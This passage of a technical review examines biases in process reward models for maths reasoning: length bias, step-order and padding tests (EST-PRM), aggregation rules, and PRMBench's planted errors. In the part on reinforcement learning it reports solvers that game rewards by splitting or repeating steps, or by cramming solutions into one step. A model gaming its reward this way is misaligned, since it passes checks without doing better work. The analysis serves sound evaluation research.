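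The significance tests are also hard to interpret. Zheng and colleagues mark a rise from 30.4% to 31.0% on MATH500, a difference of three problems out of 500, as significant at the 5% level in a paired t-test. Even if no answer changed from right to wrong, an ordinary two-sided test on 500 problems would give a p-value of about 0.08. They may have used a one-sided test or repeated runs.

Results with two stronger solvers are more encouraging. On MATH500, the full method raised accuracy from 85.2% to 90.4% for Qwen3-Next-80B and from 89.6% to 91.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1, and its choices were again shorter.

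### Models that prefer shorter text

Other models that grade text can have the opposite bias. Murugaboopathy and colleagues prompted GPT-5-mini to judge the PRM800K steps. It accepted 62.2% of the steps with 200 to 500 characters, while human annotators had marked 92.1% of them as correct. For shorter steps, the gap was 7 to 10 points. Long steps tend to come late in a solution, where GPT-5-mini was also too strict, so length may not be the whole cause.

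Reward models that score complete answers also differ in how they treat length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compares concise and wordy correct answers to mathematics questions, and finds that an older DeBERTa-based model rewards verbosity while some state-of-the-art models penalise it. The stated aim is for length not to affect the reward when correctness is the same.

By that standard, CoLD's length penalty is itself a bias, because it lowers the score of a valid step merely for being longer. At the recommended setting, the penalty is small enough to act mostly as a tie-breaker. A developer who wants concise solutions could instead add it as an explicit preference, separate from the step's correctness. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee) takes a more direct approach for models that score whole responses. It adds generated pairs of responses that separate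 content quality from verbosity to the training data, whereas CoLD uses its lengthened solutions only for testing.

### Tests beyond the padded pool

On ProcessBench, which contains no padded copies, the full method's PRM reached an average F1 of 60.9. The Qwen team's PRM trained on PRM800K, which has a similar base model, reached 56.5. The two were almost level on GSM8K, and CoLD was 5 to 7 points ahead on each of the other three sets. Removing the correlation with length didn't ruin the PRM's ability to find errors. Whether it improved that ability is uncertain, because the comparison doesn't include the CoLD team's own PRM before correction. It also doesn't include Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which scores much higher.

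Zheng and colleagues also added CoLD to VersaPRM and tested it on questions from six subject areas, including biology, economics and philosophy. In all six, accuracy rose and the chosen answers became shorter.

The CoLD paper's last application is reinforcement learning, where length bias could do the most damage because a solver can learn to write longer steps for a higher reward. The paper trains a 1.5B solver with rewards from another existing model, ReasonFlux-PRM, with and without CoLD. With CoLD, the solver was more accurate on MATH500 and wrote shorter solutions. The experiment covers only one solver and one PRM, and it does not test the length penalty alone, which might have shortened the solutions just as well.

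## Step order and number of steps: the EST-PRM tests

CoLD's edits made steps longer but kept their number and order. In EST-PRM, a set of tests from May 2026, Shihab and colleagues changed the number and order of steps and added words that make a step sound more certain. They used 4,687 solutions to test five PRMs and, for comparison, a language model prompted to act as a critic.

### Three edits and two measures

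Suppose a school buys 3 boxes of 8 pencils and 2 boxes of 5 rulers, and the question is how many items it has. The three label-preserving edits would look like this:

| Version | Steps |
|---|---|
| Original | 3 × 8 = 24 pencils; 2 × 5 = 10 rulers; 24 + 10 = 34 items |
| Added steps | 3 × 8 = 24 pencils; to summarise so far, there are 24 pencils; 2 × 5 = 10 rulers; 24 + 10 = 34 items |
| Reordered | 2 × 5 = 10 rulers; 3 × 8 = 24 pencils; 24 + 10 = 34 items |
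| Confidence words | Clearly, 3 × 8 = 24 pencils; by definition, 2 × 5 = 10 rulers; obviously, 24 + 10 = 34 items |

The added steps came from a few templates for restating or checking progress. For reordering, Shihab and colleagues tracked which steps define a quantity and which use it, so that no step would come before a step it depends on. Within that limit, they reversed the steps or moved the step with the highest PRM score to the front or the end. The confidence edit put one of seven stock phrases before every step.

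Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote five solutions to each of 1,000 problems from MATH500, GSM8K and PRMBench. For half of the data, the same model inserted a mistake near the middle of a correct solution and carried it through to a wrong answer. Shihab and colleagues labelled every solution by its final answer. A solution that reaches the right answer through faulty steps therefore counts as correct, and a step checker that rejects it looks less accurate.

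The first measure is the loss of correlation. If $S$ is a solution's score before the edit, $S'$ its score afterwards, and $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

$$\Delta\rho = \rho(S, Y) - \rho(S', Y)$$

where $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation over all solutions. The second measure is the share of solutions whose score rises by more than 10%, meaning that $S' > 1.1\,S$.

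One measure can change without the other. Adding 0.05 to every score would leave the correlation unchanged, but every score below 0.5 would rise by more than 10%. Solutions that start with very high scores never count toward the second measure, because a score of 0.92, for example, can't rise by 10% without passing 1. The share therefore mostly reflects solutions with low or middling scores, the range in which a good PRM scores wrong solutions.

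### Results by model

Each cell below gives the loss of correlation, followed by the share of scores that rose by more than 10%. A negative loss means the correlation increased. Shihab and colleagues give no shares for the critic.

| Model | Original correlation | Added steps | Reordering | Confidence words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 0.381 | 0.128 / 22.4% | 0.152 / 32.8% | 0.011 / 6.5% |
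| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.434 | 0.089 / 47.6% | 0.035 / 21.5% | 0.015 / 13.9% |
| "Skywork" entry | 0.412 | 0.048 / 11.8% | 0.115 / 30.2% | 0.020 / 9.5% |
| "DeepSeek" entry | 0.395 | 0.093 / 38.8% | 0.049 / 15.1% | 0.010 / 8.1% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-8B | 0.100 | −0.059 / 1.9% | −0.014 / 1.4% | 0.002 / 2.8% |
| Critic (Llama-3-8B-Instruct) | 0.340 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.006 |

Reordering hurt Math-Shepherd most, cutting its correlation from 0.381 to 0.229. Adding steps raised nearly half of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's scores by more than 10%, but its correlation fell less and was still 0.345, about the same as the critic's on unedited solutions.

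Confidence words had little effect on correlation, lowering it by no more than 0.020 for any model, although they raised about one in seven of the Qwen model's scores by more than 10%. Shihab and colleagues also added neutral filler text as a control. It reduced Math-Shepherd's correlation by only 0.012, compared with 0.128 for restatement steps, so extra text alone doesn't explain the larger loss.

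The critic lost at most 0.014, but it may be less stable than this suggests. It outputs 1 if it judges every step correct and 0 otherwise, so an edit changes its score only by reversing the overall verdict, whereas a PRM's average can shift by any amount.

The RLHFlow model's correlation was only 0.100 to begin with, so it had little room to fall. That low value may reflect how Shihab and colleagues obtained or combined the model's scores, because an RLHFlow PRM of the same size did much better than chance in Xu and colleagues' Best-of-N tests.

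Two of the tested models are also hard to identify. Shihab and colleagues list "Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-8B", but Skywork released PRMs in this series with only 1.5B and 7B parameters, and the 8B model is a chat model. For "deepseek-math-7b-prm" they cite *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes reinforcement learning with a PRM, but DeepSeek lists no PRM in its collection of mathematics models. The entries could be mislabelled, or they could be other models with a scoring layer added, since Shihab and colleagues scored both through their own adapter.

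The table of models also doesn't show which of RLHFlow's two 8B PRMs was tested, the one trained on DeepSeek data or *Llama3.1-8B-PRM-Mistral-Data*, though the bibliography links to the first. Only the Math-Shepherd and Qwen entries clearly match a released PRM, and the argument below relies on those two.

### How an average rewards added steps

Shihab and colleagues used the mean step score as the solution score for all five PRMs. Suppose a solution has $k$ steps with an average score of $\bar r$, and an edit adds $m$ steps with an average score of $\bar r_{\text{add}}$. If the original steps keep their scores, the new mean is

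$$S' = \frac{k\bar r + m\bar r_{\text{add}}}{k+m}$$

Subtracting the old mean, $\bar r$, gives the change:

$$S' - S = \frac{k\bar r + m\bar r_{\text{add}} - (k+m)\bar r}{k+m} = \frac{m}{k+m}\,(\bar r_{\text{add}} - \bar r)$$

The score rises whenever the added steps score above the original average. Take four steps at 0.70 and two added steps at 0.90:

| Aggregation | Four steps | With two added steps |
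|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.767 |
| Minimum | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Product | 0.240 | 0.194 |

The same six step scores make the solution look better, unchanged or worse, depending on the rule. The mean rises by 9.5% here, just under the 10% threshold. A third added step at 0.90 would raise the mean to 0.786, and the increase would then exceed the threshold.

In practice the original scores can also change, because a left-to-right PRM scores every step after an addition with new text in front of it. If the original steps change by $\delta$ on average, the full change in the mean is

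$$S' - S = \frac{m(\bar r_{\text{add}} - \bar r) + k\delta}{k+m}$$

Math-Shepherd's mean score fell by 0.027 when steps were added. Shihab and colleagues infer that the added restatement steps scored slightly below the original ones. A negative $\delta$ would produce the same fall, and they publish no step scores that would distinguish these explanations.

Even an excellent step checker would do badly on this test. Suppose it scores the steps of a wrong solution 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 and 0.05, for a mean of 0.50. Adding two accurate restatements before the mistake, each correctly scored 0.95, raises the mean to 0.65, an increase of 30%. The same addition leaves a correct solution with every step at 0.95 unchanged. The test now counts the wrong solution as inflated, even though the step checker made no error. If the solution's score were its minimum step score instead of the mean, it would have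 stayed at 0.05.

This could account for much of the Qwen model's 47.6%. The planted mistakes are near the middle, so about half of the steps in a typical wrong solution are correct and can be restated truthfully. A learned preference about the number of steps is a less natural explanation, because wrong solutions in ProcessBench tend to be longer than right ones. A PRM that had learned that pattern from its training data would lower its scores when steps are added.

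The loss of correlation is harder to explain by averaging. If every solution gained the same proportion of added steps, and those steps always got the same score, each new score would be the same linear function of the old one and the correlation would not change. The edit must therefore have affected some solutions more than others. Part of this unevenness is again arithmetic, because two added steps make up a third of a solution that had four steps but only a sixth of one that had ten. The Qwen model lost more correlation on GSM8K, where solutions are short, than overall (0.108 against 0.089). A restatement also deserves a high score if it comes before the mistake but a low score if it comes after, because it then repeats a wrong value. The rest of the unevenness could come from a real weakness in the classifier.

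Recomputing the results with the minimum and the product of the step scores would show how much of the effect depends on using the mean. This would need no new model runs if the step scores were kept. It would also be closer to how developers use these PRMs. Skywork averages step scores in its own evaluations, but Zhang and colleagues used the product for the Qwen models and recommend the last step's score for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, such as Math-Shepherd. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) also found that the last step's score worked best for a PRM trained on such labels.

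### The opposite incentive under the product

*StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) isolates the aggregation rule by applying different rules to the same step scores. (This Zheng worked on neither ProcessBench nor CoLD.) The edit deletes a step instead of adding one. If the other scores stay the same, deleting a step with score $s$ multiplies the product of the scores by $1/s$, so deleting a step that scored 0.70 raises the product by 43%, even if the step was necessary to the argument. The geometric mean, the $n$th root of the product of $n$ scores, rises only if the deleted step scored below that mean.

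For each problem, Zheng took 32 candidate solutions, deleted a step from one of them, and replaced another candidate with the shortened version. Zheng then checked whether the PRM's choice changed. In all 14 combinations of seven scoring models and two datasets, the choice changed more often under the product than under the geometric mean, by an average of 9.6 percentage points. The average gap was 10.1 points between the product and the minimum, and 12.7 points between the product and the last step.

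The effect was much smaller for the Qwen model. After Zheng excluded cases in which the replaced candidate had been a winner, the choice changed on 12 of 397 GSM8K problems under the product and 7 under the geometric mean. On MATH500 the counts were 17 and 11 out of 302. Neither difference is statistically significant in an exact test. The effect may be small because this PRM scores most valid steps close to 1, and deleting a step scored 0.99 raises the product by only 1%.

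The choice of rule hardly affected the Qwen model's accuracy on unedited pools. The product and the geometric mean both selected 447 right answers out of 500 on GSM8K. On MATH500, the product selected 372 and the geometric mean selected 369. Sensitivity to the number of steps can therefore go unnoticed in ordinary Best-of-N tests.

The number of steps matters more in reinforcement learning, where a solver can change how many steps it writes. Rahman and colleagues tried a reward that included the share of steps a generative PRM marked as correct. If one step in four is wrong, that share is 0.75. Splitting each of the three correct steps into three raises it to 0.9 without fixing the wrong step. The solver learned to break simple operations into many steps, and it ended up less accurate than with any of the other PRM-based rewards in the comparison. When another reward divided each step's reward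 by the number of steps, the solver put its entire solution into a single step.

*Stop Summation* (2025) reports a similar collapse into one very long step. The cause was a baseline that penalised responses with more steps. A baseline is the amount subtracted from each reward to show whether a response did better than the others it was compared with. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) found that a solver rewarded with the sum of its step scores can gain by repeating unnecessary steps. Its remedy is to reward the difference between neighbouring step scores, which removes the gain from repetition for the same reason as Setlur and colleagues' progress reward does. In all of these cases the incentive comes at least partly from the reward formula, and a more accurate step classifier would not remove it.

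### What reordering changes

Averaging can't explain the reordering results in the same way, because changing the order would leave the mean unchanged if each step kept its score. Any change in the mean must come from the PRM scoring the same step differently in a different position.

Shihab and colleagues suggest that Math-Shepherd's scores depend partly on a step's absolute position, and model the effect as random noise. Suppose the noise is unrelated to both correctness and the original score, and its standard deviation is $c$ times that of the original scores. The edit then divides the correlation by $\sqrt{1+c^2}$. For Math-Shepherd's correlation to fall from 0.381 to 0.229, $c$ would have to be 1.33, so the noise would vary more than the original scores.

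The paper's own plot of the scores doesn't fit this model. After reordering, the scores of wrong solutions drifted upwards, while those of correct solutions stayed roughly the same. The change was therefore related to correctness, which the formula rules out.

That pattern could also arise if a model's scores depend on whether a mistake has already occurred, rather than on a step's position. Suppose the school solution contains a mistake: "3 × 8 = 25 pencils; 2 × 5 = 10 rulers; 25 + 10 = 35 items". Many PRMs are trained on labels that mark every step after the first mistake as incorrect, so a PRM might score all three steps 0.05. Moving the rulers to the front puts a correct step before the mistake. The scores become 0.95, 0.05 and 0.05, and the mean rises from 0.05 to 0.35. A value model's scores would change in much the same way, since the chance of success is still high after the first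 step.

Some reorderings would have the opposite effect, because moving a sound step to the end can make the mistake come earlier. Shihab and colleagues don't break the results down by where the mistake ended up, so the balance between the two effects is unknown. Two of their three reordering methods also use the PRM's own scores to choose which step to move. That is reasonable for an attack on the PRM, but the results therefore don't show the effect of a typical reordering.

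Correct solutions are a cleaner test for a position cue because they contain no mistake to move. A step checker should give each step in a correct solution the same score in any valid order. In the plot, Math-Shepherd's scores for correct solutions appear to change little overall. This is evidence against a strong dependence on position alone, although rises and falls in individual solutions could cancel out.

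Reordering also made some solutions invalid. Three annotators checked 500 edited solutions and judged 11.3% of the reordered ones invalid, compared with 3.6% of those with added steps and 1.1% of those with confidence words. If a reordered solution uses a number before calculating it, a lower score is correct. Shihab and colleagues removed the cases that the annotators rejected, but most edited solutions weren't in the sample, so many invalid reorderings probably remain. These could account for some of the lost correlation by lowering the scores of correct solutions, but they don't explain well why wrong solutions scored higher.

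The planted mistakes are always near the middle, so the tests also can't show whether these PRMs judge early and late mistakes equally well. PRMBench's results by error position address this more directly.

### Three simple defences

Shihab and colleagues tried three ways of detecting edited solutions on Math-Shepherd. They set the thresholds using 1,000 unedited solutions. The last column gives the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a detector rates a random edited solution as more suspicious than a random unedited one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

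| Defence | Added steps caught | Reorderings caught | Unedited solutions flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble flagging | 19% | 34% | 5–6% | 0.72 |
| Conformal abstention | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Length-normalised flagging | 13% | 22% | 4–5% | 0.63 |

**Ensemble flagging** takes the lower of the PRM's and the critic's scores for the edited solution and raises a flag if it is more than 1.1 times the PRM's score for the original. The critic's score is either 0 (wrong) or 1 (correct). When it is 0, the lower score is also 0, so the rule can't flag an inflated solution that the critic scores as wrong. Using the lower score as the reward would make more sense, because such a solution would then earn nothing.

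The published rule also can't flag an unedited solution, because the lower of two scores never exceeds the PRM's score. The reported false alarms (5–6%) must therefore come from a somewhat different procedure.

**Conformal abstention** compares a solution's score with the range of scores for unedited solutions and rejects the solution if its score falls outside that range. Shihab and colleagues attribute the method's failure to edited solutions still having ordinary scores. A wrong solution whose score rises from 0.50 to 0.65 does look like many unedited ones. But their formula also rejects solutions with unusually low scores, when it should reject those with unusually high scores.

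**Length-normalised flagging** subtracts 0.02 from the solution score for every step, then raises a flag if the result is more than 1.1 times that of the original solution. Shihab and colleagues say it defends against added steps but can't deal with reordering, yet it caught more reorderings than added steps. This is because added steps also increase the penalty, which offsets some of the rise in score. In the earlier example, the score of 0.70 with four steps becomes 0.62 after the penalty, and 0.767 with six steps becomes 0.647. The rise is only 4%, so the rule raises no flag. Reordering doesn't change the number of steps, so the penalty offsets less of the rise.

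The penalised score would help more when used as a reward, because the two added steps would then raise it by 0.027 instead of 0.067. A penalty of 0.034 per step would remove the gain in this example, but it would also lower the score of every valid ten-step solution by 0.34.

Ensemble and length-normalised flagging both compare the edited solution with the original, but in practice a developer who receives a padded solution from a language model has no original.

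## Subtle errors written into correct solutions: PRMBench

Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBENCH* almost entirely from label-changing edits to find out which kinds of faulty step PRMs accept. They count an added restatement as a fault that a PRM should reject, whereas Shihab and colleagues treated it as a label-preserving edit.

PRMBench uses fully correct solutions from PRM800K, which the language model GPT-4o rewrote so that each contains a particular kind of fault. The benchmark has 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels. The average solution has 13.4 steps, about two of them faulty, and the first fault comes around step 8.

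### The nine categories

| Group | Category | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Non-redundancy | A step adds nothing to the solution |
| Simplicity | Non-circular logic | The argument loops back to an earlier step or assumes its own conclusion |
| Soundness | Empirical soundness | A step contradicts the given facts or established theory |
| Soundness | Step consistency | A step contradicts another step |
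| Soundness | Domain consistency | A step uses a rule that holds elsewhere but not here |
| Soundness | Confidence invariance | A step states a falsehood with unwarranted certainty |
| Sensitivity | Prerequisite sensitivity | The solution ignores a necessary condition |
| Sensitivity | Deception resistance | A subtly altered statement looks correct |
| Sensitivity | Multi-solution consistency | None: these are different correct solutions to one problem |

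**Circular logic.** The problem is to find the value of $x^3 - 2x + 1$ given that $x^2 - x - 1 = 0$. The rewritten solution assumes that the value is 2, which is correct, then substitutes $x + 1$ for $x^2$, finds that 2 fits, and concludes that the answer is 2.

One rewritten solution misses a condition. The equation $(\sqrt{x-3})^2 = 5$ is true only for $x = 8$, because $x - 3$ can't be negative under the square root. The rewritten solution treats the equation as $|x-3| = 5$ and so also includes $x = -2$.

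One solution correctly converts 1,000,000 lire to 1,250 dollars, but then confidently replaces this with a wrong result, 12,500, "after a closer look."

### PRMScore

A PRM has to accept or reject every step, using the threshold specified for that model. Suppose it rejects $a$ wrong steps and $b$ correct ones, and accepts $c$ wrong steps and $d$ correct ones. PRMScore is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding wrong steps and one for finding correct steps:

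$$\text{PRMScore} = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{2a}{2a+b+c} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{2d}{2d+b+c}$$

Song and colleagues leave the formula's weights unspecified, but *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives both as one half, which matches the published scores. These F1 scores differ from ProcessBench's, which combines two accuracies on whole solutions.

About 16% of the steps in PRMBench are wrong. In a sample of 100 steps, a PRM might reject 5 of the 16 wrong steps and accept 80 of the 84 correct ones. Its F1 would be 0.40 for wrong steps and 0.91 for correct ones, so its PRMScore, the average of the two, would be about 66 out of 100. A model that accepted all 100 steps would still score about 46.

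### Accepting correct steps and rejecting wrong ones

| Model | PRMScore | Correct steps accepted (%) | Wrong steps rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83.8 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 68.8 | 89.0 | 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 68.2 | 93.8 | 38.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 65.5 | 95.4 | 30.7 |
| ReasonEval-34B | 60.5 | 79.1 | 48.4 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 60.1 | 95.5 | 21.2 |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 47.0 | 51.5 | 61.1 |

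The human score is a rough benchmark. Three volunteers split 450 problems, with each taking three of the nine categories, so each category's score comes from one person judging 50 problems.

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and ReasonEval-7B, another open PRM, accept almost all correct steps, but also most wrong ones. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to training data in which correct steps far outnumber wrong ones. Its retraining method reduces the share of wrong steps accepted from 69.3% to 47.1%.

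Math-Shepherd has the opposite problem. It rejects twice as many of the wrong steps as Qwen's 7B model, but it also rejects nearly half of the correct ones. With 16% of steps wrong, a random guesser that is right on half of each kind of step would score only about 43. Song and colleagues describe this guesser but put its score at 50.0, which would make Math-Shepherd worse than chance. To reach 50, a guesser would need to know the true share of wrong steps.

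PRMScore also depends on the threshold. ReasonEval-34B and Qwen's 7B model have almost the same average of the two rates (63.8% and 63.0%), but Qwen's model scores 5 points higher. Correct steps are so common that rejecting even a small share of them produces many false alarms. Zheng and colleagues found the same problem in their medical benchmark, where models with similar PRMScores differed greatly in how often they rejected correct steps.

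Published scores can also change a lot with the set-up. In Song and colleagues' detailed results, Skywork-PRM-7B has a PRMScore of 65.1, accepting 88.5% of correct steps and rejecting 42.7% of wrong ones. In another of their tables, the same model scores 36.2, accepting 30.1% of correct steps and rejecting 79.7% of wrong ones. GenPRM-7B, a generative PRM, scores 50.5 in Agrawal and colleagues' comparison but 67.4 in *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026).

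### Faults that a step checker may be right to accept

Qwen's 7B model rejects only 3.5% of the redundant steps. In one example, GPT-4o added a step that correctly calculates a number for the second time. Song and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy doesn't affect correctness. They asked for separate validity and redundancy scores, but a PRM that outputs only a validity score can't mark a step as true but unnecessary. Without this category, the Qwen model's rejection rate for wrong steps would rise from 31% to about 34%, so redundancy explains little of the overall gap.

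PRMScore also depends on the labels after the first fault. A flawed solution in PRMBench has about 6.6 labeled steps from the first fault to the end, but PRMBench marks only about 2.2 of them as wrong. The correctness of steps after an error is ambiguous, as *The Weakest Link Tells It All* argues. Based on these average step counts, a PRM that found every first fault perfectly and then rejected every later step would have a PRMScore only in the low 60s. That is below the score of Qwen's 7B model, even though many training labels would teach a PRM to behave this way.

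This convention may account for some of Math-Shepherd's false alarms. Math-Shepherd scores 86.1 on the category without faults. If that score is the F1 for correct steps, it accepted about 76% of the steps there, compared with 51.5% of the correct steps in the whole benchmark. The comparison is imperfect because another language model, QwQ, wrote the solutions in that category.

### Near-perfect scores without any errors

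In the multi-solution category, Qwen's 7B model scores 99.7, ReasonEval-7B 99.5 and the human volunteer 96.2. A model that accepted every step would score 100. MetaMath-13B, a language model prompted as a critic, scores 99.5, although it rejects only 6.3% of wrong steps across the benchmark.

The multi-solution category does show whether a model raises false alarms on correct solutions, but false alarms lower F1 only slightly. A model that wrongly rejected one step in ten would still score 94.7. The near-perfect scores also raise the average for the sensitivity group. Qwen's 7B model averages 75.5 on sensitivity and 71.0 on soundness, but its sensitivity average falls to about 63 without the multi-solution category. Its apparent advantage on subtle conditions over plain errors therefore depends on that category.

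### Accuracy by error position

Song and colleagues found that PRMs, including Math-Shepherd and ReasonEval-7B, detect later errors more often than earlier ones, while proprietary language models perform about equally well at every position. They plot these results without giving values, but we can check them roughly against their figures for each category, because some kinds of error tend to come earlier than others. The last four columns give the percentage of wrong steps that each model rejects.

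| Category | Average first faulty step | Math-Shepherd-7B | ReasonEval-7B | Qwen 7B PRM | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-circular logic | 4.9 | 58.6 | 13.6 | 16.3 | 66.2 |
| Prerequisite sensitivity | 6.2 | 54.5 | 15.4 | 18.1 | 34.7 |
| Domain consistency | 6.8 | 60.5 | 23.8 | 39.1 | 80.4 |
| Non-redundancy | 7.8 | 43.7 | 25.1 | 3.5 | 70.4 |
| Empirical soundness | 8.0 | 68.0 | 23.7 | 43.3 | 55.4 |
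| Deception resistance | 8.3 | 62.8 | 16.9 | 37.3 | 39.3 |
| Step consistency | 9.1 | 68.6 | 29.4 | 37.6 | 74.3 |
| Confidence invariance | 11.4 | 75.1 | 29.0 | 60.5 | 56.5 |

Across the eight categories, the correlation between position and rejection rate is 0.61 for Math-Shepherd, 0.79 for ReasonEval-7B, 0.71 for Qwen's PRM and about zero for GPT-4o. These correlations fit the plotted trend, but eight points is a small sample, and the categories differ in more than position. A confident falsehood usually comes near the end, and in the lire example it contradicts a result that the solution has just stated. Such a contradiction may be easier to detect than a missing condition, wherever it appears.

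*Socratic-PRMBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025), for which GPT-4o also wrote errors into correct solutions, has the same difficulty. ReasonEval-7B averages 50.9 on errors made while restating the problem, which first appear at step 1.5 on average, and 73.2 on errors made while combining results, which first appear at step 7.2. But GPT-4o's score also rises, from 61.5 on restatement errors to 75.1 on errors made while checking earlier work (step 6.9). Since GPT-4o showed no such trend on PRMBench, the kind of error probably explains part of the increase.

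If position has an effect of its own, that effect could be legitimate. A later step comes with more context, and a value model should lower its score more for a late mistake because the solver has less chance to recover. Position could also be a shortcut cue, learned from training labels that stay "incorrect" after the first mistake. *MPBench* (2025), which tests reasoning about images and text, found that judgments of individual steps sometimes improved at later positions, and suggested extra context and biased training data as explanations.

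Results on correct steps could separate these explanations. A PRM biased against late steps in general would also reject more correct steps near the end, while one that uses context well would not. Song and colleagues break down results by position only for the wrong steps.

### Step scores and the choice of answers

Song and colleagues also ran a Best-of-8 test on solutions by QwQ, scoring each solution by the product of its step scores. Math-Shepherd selected a correct answer 74.3% of the time on average over MATH and OlympiadBench, and Qwen's 7B model did so 73.4% of the time, even though Qwen's model has the higher PRMScore (65.5, compared with 47.0 for Math-Shepherd).

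Somers' D measures how well the two rankings agree. It is roughly the share of model pairs that both measures rank in the same order, minus the share that they rank in opposite orders. For seven PRMs, it was −0.05. A larger comparison in the same paper, with thirteen PRMs and four test sets, gives 0.28, and 0.50 on GSM8K alone. The relation between step scores and answer selection is therefore weak, though stronger in the larger comparison.

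The seven PRMs' Best-of-8 results also lie within 2.4 points of each other, so small random differences could change their order. The experiment has no random-choice baseline for measuring how much any of them helped. The majority vote reached only 56.1%, about 17 points below every PRM. That is surprisingly low, since a majority vote beat several PRMs in the Qwen team's tests. The experiment could have had a problem matching equivalent answers.

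### Whether the planted errors give themselves away

A machine-written error can contain a shortcut cue. In Song and colleagues' example of a step contradiction, the faulty step begins "Incorrectly substitute". A classifier could reject the step because of the word "Incorrectly", without checking the algebra. Less obvious changes in wording or format could have the same effect.

Such clues would make errors easier to find and raise benchmark scores, so they couldn't explain why PRMs miss so many errors. Style could also make errors harder to find. If GPT-4o writes more fluently than the original solutions and a PRM rewards fluent text, the PRM could score the edited steps higher.

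Five volunteers checked 10% of the PRMBench items. They judged more than 92% of the edits to be correct and reasonable, and more than 98% to differ from the original. They were instructed to check whether the solution was plausible and contained the intended kind of error, but not whether the edited step stood out in style. Mislabelled items can't explain the low rejection rates. Even if the remaining 8% contained no errors, a perfect checker would still reject roughly 92% of the steps marked as wrong.

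Checks of other planted errors found similar or higher rates of doubtful cases. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports a hand audit of 40 errors planted in research papers, of which 33 were valid, 5 were ambiguous and 2 were not errors. In Zheng and colleagues' medical benchmark, physicians who independently marked the same 5,763 steps agreed on 84.7% of them.

For EST-PRM, Shihab and colleagues reviewed 200 of the solutions into which a language model had inserted mistakes, and found that 98% kept the original tone and formatting. But a classifier may detect patterns that a human reader overlooks. A stricter test would be to train a classifier to recognise edited steps without seeing the problem or the earlier steps. If it did much better than chance, the edits would contain usable clues. Song and colleagues report no such test.

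Planted errors can also be easier to find than natural ones. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) gave twelve language models real and planted bugs in the same hardware designs. The models missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 planted ones. Each planted bug changed a single operator, while GPT-4o rewrote whole steps to create the errors in PRMBench, so the gap may be smaller there.

The 4B version of GPRM, a generative PRM, was first trained on solutions with planted errors. It then scored 72.9 on PRMBench, 5.5 points above GenPRM-7B, and 72.3 on ProcessBench, 2 points below it. Training on planted errors may therefore help a model detect other planted errors more than natural ones. However, the two models also differ in design, since GPRM receives the later steps as well as the earlier ones. After further training, the 4B model matched GenPRM-7B on ProcessBench. A 14B version scored 74.6 on PRMBench,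 9 points below the human score.

Training on planted errors can fail even when they closely match natural ones. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), the mistakes planted in multiplication problems covered nearly all of the model's natural mistakes, yet training on them did not teach the model to correct itself.

PRMBench has another possible shortcut because its original solutions come from the training and test sets of PRM800K. A PRM trained on that dataset may have seen the correct version and could reject an edited step just because it looks unfamiliar. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) leaves models trained on PRM800K out of its PRMBench comparison for this reason. Any advantage seems small, since the Qwen team's PRM trained on PRM800K scores 58.3, below the 65.5 of the team's released 7B model.

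### What a missed error can reveal about cues

PRMBench measures whether a PRM detects errors, but a missed error doesn't show why the PRM missed it. A PRM may accept a false step because it can't do the mathematics, its threshold is too low, or it predicts that the solver will recover. It may also be responding to a shortcut cue such as style.

One of Song and colleagues' examples shows how hard it is to infer the cause from the scores. The solution to a trigonometry problem spends six steps on a detour through the formula for a sum of sines, although the problem needs a product. Math-Shepherd scores these steps between 72 and 79 out of 100, then gives 36 to the step that states the final answer, which is correct. The PRM missed the faulty steps, but a simple preference for right answers can't explain the low score for the last one.

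PRMBench's confidence category doesn't isolate the effect of a confident tone, because it contains only the confident version of each false statement. If a confident tone made PRMs more lenient, they should do badly on these statements, but Qwen's 7B model rejects 60.5% of them, its best result in any category. This doesn't rule out an effect of tone, because the errors also come late and may be easier to recognise. To isolate tone, a researcher would need to give the PRM the same false statement at the same position, once in plain wording and once in confident wording.

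## Style, mismatched questions and training against the score: PRM-BiasBench

PRM-BiasBench compares a PRM's scores for the same solution before and after a single kind of edit, which PRMBench does not do. In March 2026, Tiwari and colleagues used it to test Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and Skywork's 7B PRM. They also trained a small solver to raise PRM scores, because a weakness that hardly matters on ordinary solutions can become serious once a solver can exploit it.

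### Eight edits

PRM-BiasBench starts from ProcessBench solutions, which GPT-4o edited in eight ways. Four of the edits change only the style of the steps. The table shows all eight applied to the pen problem and gives the mean change in the solution's score.

| Edit | Example | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | "Subtract 9 from 24 to get 15" becomes "Taking 9 from 24 leaves 15" | −0.01 | −0.02 |
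| More words | "24 − 9 = 15" becomes "Maya now gives away 9 of her 24 pens, which leaves 24 − 9 = 15" | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | The same change in reverse | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | "Maya had 24 and gave away 9, so 15 are left" becomes "15 are left, since Maya had 24 and gave away 9" | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Question swapped | A question about two ropes, then the pen solution | −0.32 | −0.20 |
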